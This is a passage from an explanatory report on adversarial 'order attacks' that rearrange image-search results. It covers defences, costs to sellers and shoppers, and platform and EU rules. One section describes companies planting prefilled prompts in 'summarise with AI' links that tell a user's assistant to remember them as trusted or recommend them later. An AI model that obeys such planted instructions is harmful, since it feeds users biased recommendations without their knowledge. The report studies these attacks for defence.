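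The loss looks larger as a proportion of the model's original accuracy. Training with the anti-collapse triplet lost about half of the model's correct first results on CUB and about a quarter on Stanford Online Products. A shop using this defense would have lower accuracy across all its searches, although probably very few of them involve an attack.

Training also takes much longer, because the method runs an attack before each weight update, with 32 steps in these experiments. A version with a single attack step is faster and loses less accuracy. On Stanford Online Products, using one step raised the anti-collapse model's clean Recall@1 from 47.5% to 53.6% but lowered its robustness score from 50.8 to 40.5.

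### Testing a defended model with the order attack

In an appendix to their paper on the order attack, Zhou and colleagues ran the attack against a model trained with the 2020 defence, the embedding-shifted triplet. The next table compares the white-box results for five items with those for the undefended model. Each cell gives τ and then the mean rank of the chosen items:

| Budget (ε) | Fashion-MNIST: undefended | Fashion-MNIST: defended | Stanford Online Products: undefended | Stanford Online Products: defended |
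|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.286, 4.5 | 0.098, 2.0 | 0.396, 5.6 | 0.216, 2.1 |
| 4/255 | 0.412, 9.1 | 0.176, 2.1 | 0.448, 4.9 | 0.306, 2.4 |
| 8/255 | 0.548, 12.7 | 0.271, 2.4 | 0.476, 4.2 | 0.381, 2.6 |
| 16/255 | 0.599, 13.4 | 0.384, 3.1 | 0.481, 4.1 | 0.526, 3.2 |

On Fashion-MNIST, with an attack budget of 4/255, the defence cut the share of pairs in the attacker's order from 71% to 59% (chance would give 50%). On Stanford Online Products, the defence helped less as the budget grew, and at 16/255 the attack did slightly better on the defended model than on the undefended one. This also happened with 10 and 25 items. Zhou and colleagues call the defence moderately effective and leave further analysis to later work.

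The reversal doesn't prove that the defence made the model easier to attack. Zhou and colleagues do not state the attack's settings for this test, including the weight ξ that balances order against position. If they kept the weight of 1,000 from their main experiments, the score of 0.481 understates how well the attack can do against the undefended model, because it did better with a weight of 100 even at 4/255. A better choice of weight might also raise the scores on the defended model.

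There may also be a real effect. Zhou and colleagues suspected that each step of the search moved the query's embedding too far for fine control. A defended model responds less to each step, so the attacker can position the embedding more precisely, and a large budget still lets the attacker move it far enough. The mean ranks are consistent with this, since the chosen items stayed close to the top of the defended model's list at every budget. A shopper would therefore see even less sign of a successful attack.

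The defence did more against an attacker who could see only the top 50 results. With the SPSA search and a budget of 16/255, τ_S for five items fell from 0.490 to 0.179 on Fashion-MNIST and from 0.303 to 0.069 on Stanford Online Products. But τ_S for 25 items on Stanford Online Products rose from 0.103 to 0.162, probably because fewer items dropped off the defended model's list.

The appendix also doesn't report the defended models' accuracy on unaltered inputs, so it doesn't show how much the defense reduced that accuracy. Zhou and colleagues didn't repeat the order test with the anti-collapse triplet, which they published later.

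### Why a smaller shift may not protect the order

Reducing how far perturbations move embeddings helps less against order attacks than against other attacks. If a perturbation moves the query's embedding by at most δ, its distance to any item changes by at most δ. One item could come closer by δ while another moves away by δ, so two items are certain to keep their order only if their distances from the query differ by more than 2δ.

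In the two-dimensional example, A is 1.00 from the query and B is 1.10 away, so a shift of less than 0.05 cannot swap them. On Stanford Online Products, the anti-collapse triplet reduced the average shift at 8/255 from 1.685 to 0.532. A shift of 0.532 is guaranteed to preserve the order of two items only if their distances from the query differ by more than twice that, about 1.06, and the largest possible difference on a unit sphere is 2. This is enough to keep some unrelated items away from the top, but competing products at the top of a list will usually be much closer together. The bound is for the worst case, and an attacker still has to find a perturbation that moves the query in the right direction.

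### Newer training methods

Later methods control how difficult the training examples are. Hardness manipulation perturbs each triplet only until it reaches a chosen level of difficulty, which makes training more efficient. CA-TRIDE perturbs anchors and candidates separately and adjusts the attack according to how far the model has collapsed. Kira and colleagues include both methods in their estimate of 15 to 26 points of lost accuracy.

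Ke addresses a different use of embeddings, sorting unlabelled images into groups. Here an attacker may be able to alter both images in a comparison, whereas earlier defences assumed one was fixed. Ke's method trains several models together, each with a different part of the training images left out, so that one perturbation is less likely to fool them all. The models also share information about their robustness during training. Ke reports a negligible loss of accuracy, but for grouping images rather than ordering them.

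Other researchers start from a large pretrained model, such as CLIP, and try to make it robust without losing what it has learned. One method, FARE, adjusts CLIP's image network so that the embedding of an attacked image stays close to the original model's embedding of the clean image. It needs no labels. This aim suits ranking, because an attacked query with the same embedding as the clean query produces the original order. But the two embeddings have to be very close to preserve that order, as the calculation above shows.

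Kira and colleagues applied this idea to place recognition, which locates a camera by finding the most similar photograph in a database of known locations. They tested SuperVLAD and BoQ, two recent models built on the image model DINOv2. With changes of 1/255 and no defence, the models ranked the right place first for at most 0.2% of queries on four benchmarks, so starting from a stronger model did not protect them by itself.

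Their training penalty has three parts. The first is the ordinary penalty on clean images. The second requires an attacked query to rank its most distant correct match above the five nearest wrong ones. Since a rank changes in jumps, they use a smooth version:

soft rank = 1 + sum over wrong matches of σ((d(query, correct) − d(query, wrong)) / 0.05)

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A wrong match that is 0.1 closer than the correct one adds about 0.88 to the soft rank, and one that is 0.1 further away adds about 0.12. The third part of the penalty is an anchor like FARE's. It keeps the attacked query's embedding close to the original model's embedding of the clean photo.

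They also check for collapse after each validation check by comparing the ten nearest neighbours of each of 256 fixed images with those in the original model. They stop training if the average overlap falls below 15%.

Kira and colleagues decided in advance to lose at most five points of clean Recall@1 on the validation images. Within that limit, the right place still ranked first for 47.3% of attacked queries with SuperVLAD and 55.3% with BoQ, averaged over attack budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. Plain adversarial training had no usable version within the limit and did better only after losing about three times as much clean accuracy.

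The advantage was smaller on the test sets. Compared with the most robust version from plain training, the new method was equally robust at 2/255 and kept about ten more points of clean accuracy, but it was six to nine points less robust at 4/255. It lost up to 24 points of clean accuracy on two benchmarks whose photos differ greatly from the training photos, so limiting the loss of clean accuracy on validation images doesn't guarantee the same limit on other photos.

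These results cover only the top-ranked photograph. An attack counts as a failure if any correct photograph still ranks first, even if the attacker has reordered all the photographs below it. In a shop's search results, where five similar lamps may all be correct matches, a model could score perfectly on this measure and still let an attacker choose which lamp comes first.

### Changing the photo or the scores before ranking

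A platform can also compress, blur or resize each photo before computing its embedding, without changing the model. This may remove part of a faint perturbation. Suppose the system rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 8. An attacker who raises a value from 120 to 121 achieves nothing, because both round to 120. But raising a value from 123 to 124 changes the rounded value by eight, from 120 to 128. An attacker who knows the rule can concentrate on values near a rounding boundary.

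Real compression is more complicated, but the difficulty is similar. Zhou and colleagues note that many defences of this type remain vulnerable to attacks designed for them. An attacker who searches through the live service doesn't need to know the rule. Some defences only hide the gradient, which hinders a white-box attack without making the ranking more stable.

Processing the photos can also worsen results when nobody is attacking. Blur removes detail that may distinguish two similar products, and even faint random changes reordered products on SnapShop. A platform would therefore need to measure how many correct matches it loses and how often the order of close matches changes.

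Correcting the scores is another option, at least against altered catalogue images. Some images naturally lie close to many unrelated queries, and search engineers have methods for lowering the rank of these "hubs". Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, deliberately created a hub by using 100 sample captions to alter one image with a budget of 16/255. The altered image came first for more than 21,000 of 25,000 test captions, while the most common natural hub came first for only 102.

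The correction methods failed against hubs aimed only at queries about one subject, even when the attacker did not try to avoid the correction. This narrower attack is more relevant because a seller usually wants to appear in searches for one type of product. An order attack on the query creates no hub, because the catalogue stays the same.

### A guarantee for the top of the list

Certification proves that no attack within a stated limit can cause a particular change, whereas tests only show how a defence performs against the attacks that researchers tried. *RobustMask* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a certified defence for models that rank text documents.

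The system makes many copies of a document and hides randomly chosen words in each. The ranker compares each copy with a competing document to decide which matches the query better, and a majority vote across the copies sets the order of the two documents. An attacker who changes a few words cannot control which copies will show the changed words.

A simplified example shows how this leads to a guarantee. Suppose a document has 100 words and each copy shows ten of them. If the attacker changes five words, about 58% of possible copies show none of the changed words, so their votes stay the same. The attacker can change at most the other 42%. If the competing document originally won 95% of the votes, it keeps at least 53% and remains ahead. If the attacker changes ten words, only about 33% of the copies are unaffected, so this argument gives no guarantee.

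Liu and colleagues certify that, for a given query, no document ranked below position K can enter the top K if an attacker replaces at most R of its words. If K is 10, for example, an attacker could not move the 11th-ranked document into the top ten by replacing R or fewer of its words.

The guarantee doesn't cover the order within the top ten, so an attacker could in principle reverse all ten documents without violating it. It also applies only to changes in documents, not in the query. The formal definition counts replaced words in a document of fixed length, so it doesn't directly cover added sentences like those CRAFT generates. However, Liu and colleagues also tested their system against keyword stuffing and other phrase-level attacks.

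A guarantee for every value of K would cover much more than a guarantee for a single value. No lower document could enter the top one, the top two, the top three and so on, so an attacker could not raise a document by even one place within the word limit. They could still lower a document by making its text worse, but sellers seldom want to do that to their own listings.

Even the narrower guarantee currently covers only part of the results. Liu and colleagues certified just over 20% of candidates in the top-ten test against changes to up to 30% of a document's words. In ordinary tests, their defence reduced the success rate of an attack called PRADA from 57.4% to 16.7%. It lowered two standard measures of ranking quality by 1% to 2%, compared with roughly 3% to 5% for an earlier certified method. However, the ranker has to compare many copies of each document, which adds computation to every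 search.

The masking method doesn't transfer easily to the original order attack on photos. It works on text because an attacker changes a limited number of words, so many of the masked copies contain none of the changed words. The order attack slightly changes nearly every pixel, so any visible part of the photo would include some of those changes. A certificate for images would instead have to limit how far the embedding can move. To guarantee a full order, that limit would have to be less than half the smallest gap in distance between neighbouring items.

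## What a changed order costs platforms, sellers and users

Protecting the order of close matches reduces accuracy or takes computing time, so a platform needs to know how much harm a changed order would do. Higher results get more clicks, but rankers also try to put the best items first, so click counts alone don't show how much position matters. To measure the effect of position, a platform has to move the same item and count its clicks again.

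### What happens to clicks when an item moves

The European Commission's *Antitrust* (2017), a press release about its €2.42 billion fine against Google, reports that the top result in desktop web search received about 35% of clicks on unpaid results. The first ten results together received about 95%, and the first result on page two only about 1%. When the first result was moved to third place, it lost about half its clicks. CMO's *EU fines Google $2.72 billion* confirms that this drop was measured in experiments that moved the same result. The press release does not state how many searches the experiments covered.

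A larger experiment on the travel site Expedia showed some customers hotels in random order. Ursu analysed the data in a University of Chicago dissertation. The data cover 166,036 searches from November 2012 to June 2013, about a third of them in random order. A good hotel is as likely to appear at the bottom of a random list as at the top, so any advantage of the higher places must come from position.

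In the random lists, a hotel in the first five places was 6.2 percentage points more likely to get a click than one in 21st place or lower. The advantage was 2.7 points for places six to ten, 1.4 points for places 11 to 15, and 0.8 points for places 16 to 20. Once a customer had clicked, position made no measurable difference to whether they booked, so a high place brings a hotel more bookings by getting it more clicks.

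In Expedia's normal order, hotels ranked higher also got more bookings per click. Ursu takes this as evidence that ordinary sales data overstate the effect of position, since the better hotels are already near the top.

A smaller test suggests why people click less on lower results. Expedia sometimes put an ad for an unnamed discount hotel in fifth place. This pushed the fifth hotel down to sixth without changing the order of the hotels. The displaced hotel's chance of a click fell by about two percentage points, although the margin of error was almost as large. Ursu concludes that looking further down the list takes effort, and that customers were not simply treating a high place as a sign of quality.

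Both sets of evidence have limits when applied to image search in a shop. The Commission's figures are for web pages, and a grid of product photos may spread clicks more evenly. Expedia released only searches with at least one click, and a disproportionate number of them ended in a booking, so the results may not apply to people who only browse.

### A swap between first and third place

Suppose lamp A is first and lamp C is third in the results for a shopper's photo, and an order attack swaps them. Before the attack, searches with this photo produce 1,000 clicks, and A gets 350 of them, using the Commission's figure of 35%. In third place, A gets half as many clicks, or 175.

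The Commission gives no figure for a result that moves up, so assume that the move doubles C's clicks. Assume also that 4% of clicks lead to a sale at any position, since position made no difference to bookings per click on Expedia, and that each sale earns the seller €10. C's gain then depends on how popular it was in third place:

| Lamp | Clicks before | Clicks after | Sales before | Sales after | Change in profit |
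|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 350 | 175 | 14 | 7 | −€70 |
| C, if as popular as A | 175 | 350 | 7 | 14 | +€70 |
| C, if less popular than A | 100 | 200 | 4 | 8 | +€40 |

A loses half its sales even though it is only two places lower and still on the page. If C is as popular as A, the swap transfers seven sales from A's seller to C's. If C is less popular, the two lamps together sell 15 instead of 18, and the missing customers either buy something else or leave.

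In this example, C gains only €40 to €70 for every 1,000 clicks that the attacker can steer through the altered query photo, which also limits what C's maker would pay for the attack. An altered catalogue photo could earn far more, because it would affect every later search.

### Who bears the loss

The seller whose product is pushed down the ranking loses the most and may never learn why, because sales also fall when a competitor cuts its price or demand drops. The seller also cannot see which photos shoppers searched with.

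Much larger demotions show how much a business can depend on its position. After Google demoted rival price-comparison services, the European Commission found that traffic to certain rivals suddenly fell by 85% in the United Kingdom, up to 92% in Germany and 80% in France. But even the highest-ranked rival appeared on page four on average, so an order attack within the first page would cause far smaller losses.

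The buyer's loss depends on how different the products are. Someone who would be equally happy with either lamp loses almost nothing, and gains if C is cheaper. Someone who would have preferred A has to look further down the list or settle for C. The published version of Ursu's study, *The Power of Rankings*, uses a model of how people search to estimate the cost of this extra effort, at an average of $1.92 per place in the list. The hotels in the Expedia data cost about $160 a night. Some earlier estimates, made without randomly ordered lists, were as high as $35 per place.

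An order attack that rearranges a few similar products would harm each buyer much less than reordering the whole list could. In a simulation, Ursu sorted hotels by their estimated value to customers instead of by Expedia's method, and the average customer gained the equivalent of $28.69, about a fifth of the purchase price. At least 40% of this gain came from less searching.

Advertisers who pay for a position have some protection from order attacks. On Expedia, sellers bid for reserved positions and pay only when someone clicks, and the winner keeps the same position on every page of results. Attacking the order of the ordinary results doesn't move a reserved advertisement. If the attack draws clicks away, the advertiser loses sales but also pays less. But the auction also considers each seller's ranking score, so if photos affect that score, a seller who raised it with an altered photo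 might win the position with a lower bid.

When a service ranks advertisements within a feed, the advertiser's loss is harder to identify. *Causal Estimation of Position Bias in Recommender Systems Using Marketplace Instruments* (2022) explains that an advertisement's clicks depend on both its position and its relevance, and that it is very difficult to separate the two effects without an experiment. The service it describes was wary of experiments because they can reduce revenue. An advertiser with even less data could easily blame a weak advertisement for a drop in clicks that came from a worse position.

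The platform may lose nothing at first. Ursu reports that travel sites charge hotels a commission of 10% to 25%. If a shop takes 15% on €50 lamps, it loses €22.50 per 1,000 clicks from the swap when C is the less popular lamp, and nothing when the two are equally popular. The swap that most harms A's seller may therefore leave the platform's revenue unchanged, which makes revenue a poor warning signal.

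### Whether the ranker could learn the false order

An attack could do longer-lasting harm to a platform if its ranker learns from clicks. Ursu describes travel sites whose rankings depend partly on each product's past clicks and purchases. An attack that moves C to first place brings C more clicks. If the ranker counts these clicks as a sign that shoppers prefer C, it could then rank C higher even for people who search with unaltered photos.

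This is a hypothesis. Zhou and colleagues' tests ended with the list of results and did not follow clicks or later training.

One reason to doubt it is that platforms can correct clicks for position. *Counterfactual Learning to Rank using Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation* (2020) describes estimating how many more clicks a result would have received if ranked first, then adding them before training. In the lamp example with the less popular C, the raw counts after the attack are 200 clicks for C and 175 for A, which would teach the ranker the wrong order. If the correction doubles A's clicks because A was in third place, A's count becomes 350 and A is ahead again.

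The correction works without detecting the attack, because the platform knows where it displayed each product. Its accuracy depends on how well the platform estimates the effect of position, and a platform that trains on raw clicks lacks this protection. Training on sales per click should also be safer, since on Expedia that rate did not depend on position.

A single altered photo would add very little false click data in a large shop, so it could probably affect only products with little other data. The attack would not affect the training of a model that sorts purely by visual similarity and never trains on clicks.

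### Two views of the practical risk

Zhou and colleagues argue that competitors selling top-ranked products could exploit the weakness, and that it may justify building more robust and fairer ranking models. They tested only whether an attack can change the order, but the evidence from Google and Expedia supports their claim that the order affects clicks and sales. Platforms might not notice when abuse begins, which is another reason to address the weakness early.

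In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue that researchers have concentrated on sophisticated attacks while real attackers use simple ones. They found no incident involving adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model, in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures and misuse. A photo altered to carry out an order attack would be an adversarial example.

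They also examined a commercial detector of phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 phishing pages. Most of these were unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, they found simple tricks that attackers had used for decades.

The effort an attack takes is central to the argument of Apruzzese and colleagues, since an attacker with a choice of methods will take the easier one. Researchers usually measure that effort by the number of queries, which leaves out the attacker's time. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution. The third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues describe time as a more relevant measure than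 queries.

This evidence has gaps. A database of reported incidents can't include attacks that nobody noticed, and "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" concedes that real attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it yet. Some of the evidence also comes from phishing detection, which is a different task from ranking.

The argument about gradients is weak against the black-box order attack, which doesn't need the target's gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) similarly notes that an attacker could try random changes to a malicious file and keep the best one. Zhou and colleagues' random search worked this way and clearly beat chance.

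Search services also give attackers more feedback than many other systems. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) considers gradient-based attacks impractical against software that detects network intrusions, partly because outsiders aren't meant to query it. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam filter, which has four layers and doesn't respond immediately, so a spammer may not know what caused a rejection. An image search, by contrast, returns results to anyone who uploads a picture, usually within seconds.

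Laboratory results can still overstate the danger to live services. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that common experimental mistakes make attacks on commercial image classifiers look more effective in research papers than they are. This criticism applies less to the order attack on five products, which did at least as well on live services as in the laboratory. But a real attacker would also have to get shoppers to use the altered photos.

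### Hidden prompts in use by real companies

Companies have already tried to influence AI recommendations by a much simpler method. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes websites with buttons that offer to summarise a page with an AI assistant. Clicking one opens the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains the summary request and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. If the assistant stores this instruction, it may favour the company weeks later, when the user asks about something else.

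Microsoft's researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All 31 were real businesses rather than criminal groups, and one was a security company. The most aggressive prompts tried to store whole passages of advertising. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools, including website plugins, whose makers advertise them as a way to gain visibility in AI answers.

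The report counts attempts and gives no success rate. The count covers only links in the email Microsoft reviewed, and the number of companies using the method could be much higher. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some behaviours people had reported earlier. Microsoft also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells both an AI assistant and the security software that the report recommends for finding these links.

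These prompts differ from an order attack on a photo in almost every respect:

| | Order attack on a query photo | Prompts that Microsoft found |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Pixel values | Words in a link |
| Preparation | Often 100 or more test searches per photo | Installing a free plugin |
| Aim | A chosen order of several products | Favourable treatment of one company |
| Duration | Each search with the altered photo | Until the user deletes the stored memory |
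| What an investigator can read | Almost nothing | The prompt and the stored memory |
| Measured success | About 70% of pairs in the wanted order on live services, for five products | None reported |
| Known users | Researchers | 31 companies |

These studies measure how well order attacks work, but none confirms that they are used commercially. Companies are known to use hidden prompts, but the success of those prompts has not been measured. Microsoft's findings support the view that companies choose methods that take little effort, since a plugin requires no knowledge of how the assistant works. They also show that ordinary businesses will manipulate a recommendation when the tools are free and easy to install. If someone released an equally simple tool for altering product photos, the argument that order attacks take too much effort would become much weaker.

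The same reasoning applies to laboratory attacks on language-model rankers. Adding persuasive text to a listing takes less preparation than altering pixels, so it is closer to what companies already do.

The two views also lead to different conclusions about testing and defence. A platform can easily test its own ranker with the order attack, because it can run thousands of searches without affecting customers. Adversarial training is much harder to justify before anyone has seen abuse, since it lowers accuracy for every shopper.

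### What platform policies and EU law cover

Google's spam policies now count attempts to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search as spam. According to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026), Google made this change on 15 May 2026 and described it as a clarification. Sites that break the policies may rank lower or disappear from the results. Google finds violations with automated systems and, when necessary, human reviewers.

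Google's policies specifically forbid several methods, such as hidden text, lists of repeated keywords and paid links that influence ranking. They don't mention images with altered pixels, but their general definition covers any technique that manipulates Google's systems into featuring content prominently. That definition applies to images as well as web pages, so a website that altered its own pictures to rank higher would probably break the rules.

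Rules about content in search results apply less clearly to a query-side order attack, because the altered photo is the search input and doesn't have to appear in the results. Google's ban on sending automated searches without permission, including searches to check a site's rank, would still cover the attacker's preparation. The ban could also restrict outside researchers who want to test the ranker without Google's permission.

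The prompts that Microsoft found may also fall outside these policies, because Google's wording concerns responses in Google Search and the prompts change what a personal assistant remembers.

EU competition law deals mainly with platforms that reorder results in their own favour. The 2017 decision required Google to use the same methods to position rival comparison services as it used for its own. The EU's Court of Justice dismissed Google's appeal on 10 September 2024, and comparison services are claiming damages from Google in a case before the UK's Competition Appeal Tribunal (2025).

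The Digital Markets Act now contains a general rule of this kind for gatekeepers, the very large platforms designated by the Commission. Article 6(5), quoted in PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services*, forbids a gatekeeper to rank its own products and services more favourably than similar ones from other companies, and requires transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions for ranking. A gatekeeper that arranged the input of a language-model ranker to favour its own products would probably break this rule.

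The rule against platforms favouring their own products offers less help to a seller displaced by an outsider. The seller would first have to show that someone manipulated the order. In the Google case, the Commission could examine internal documents and 5.2 terabytes of search results from about 1.7 billion searches, whereas a lamp seller has only a fall in sales as evidence.

Google's policies set rules for websites, and Article 6(5), as PPC Land quotes it, limits how a gatekeeper treats its competitors. Neither requires a platform to test its ranker against manipulation by outsiders. Other EU laws also deal with ranking and may require such tests.
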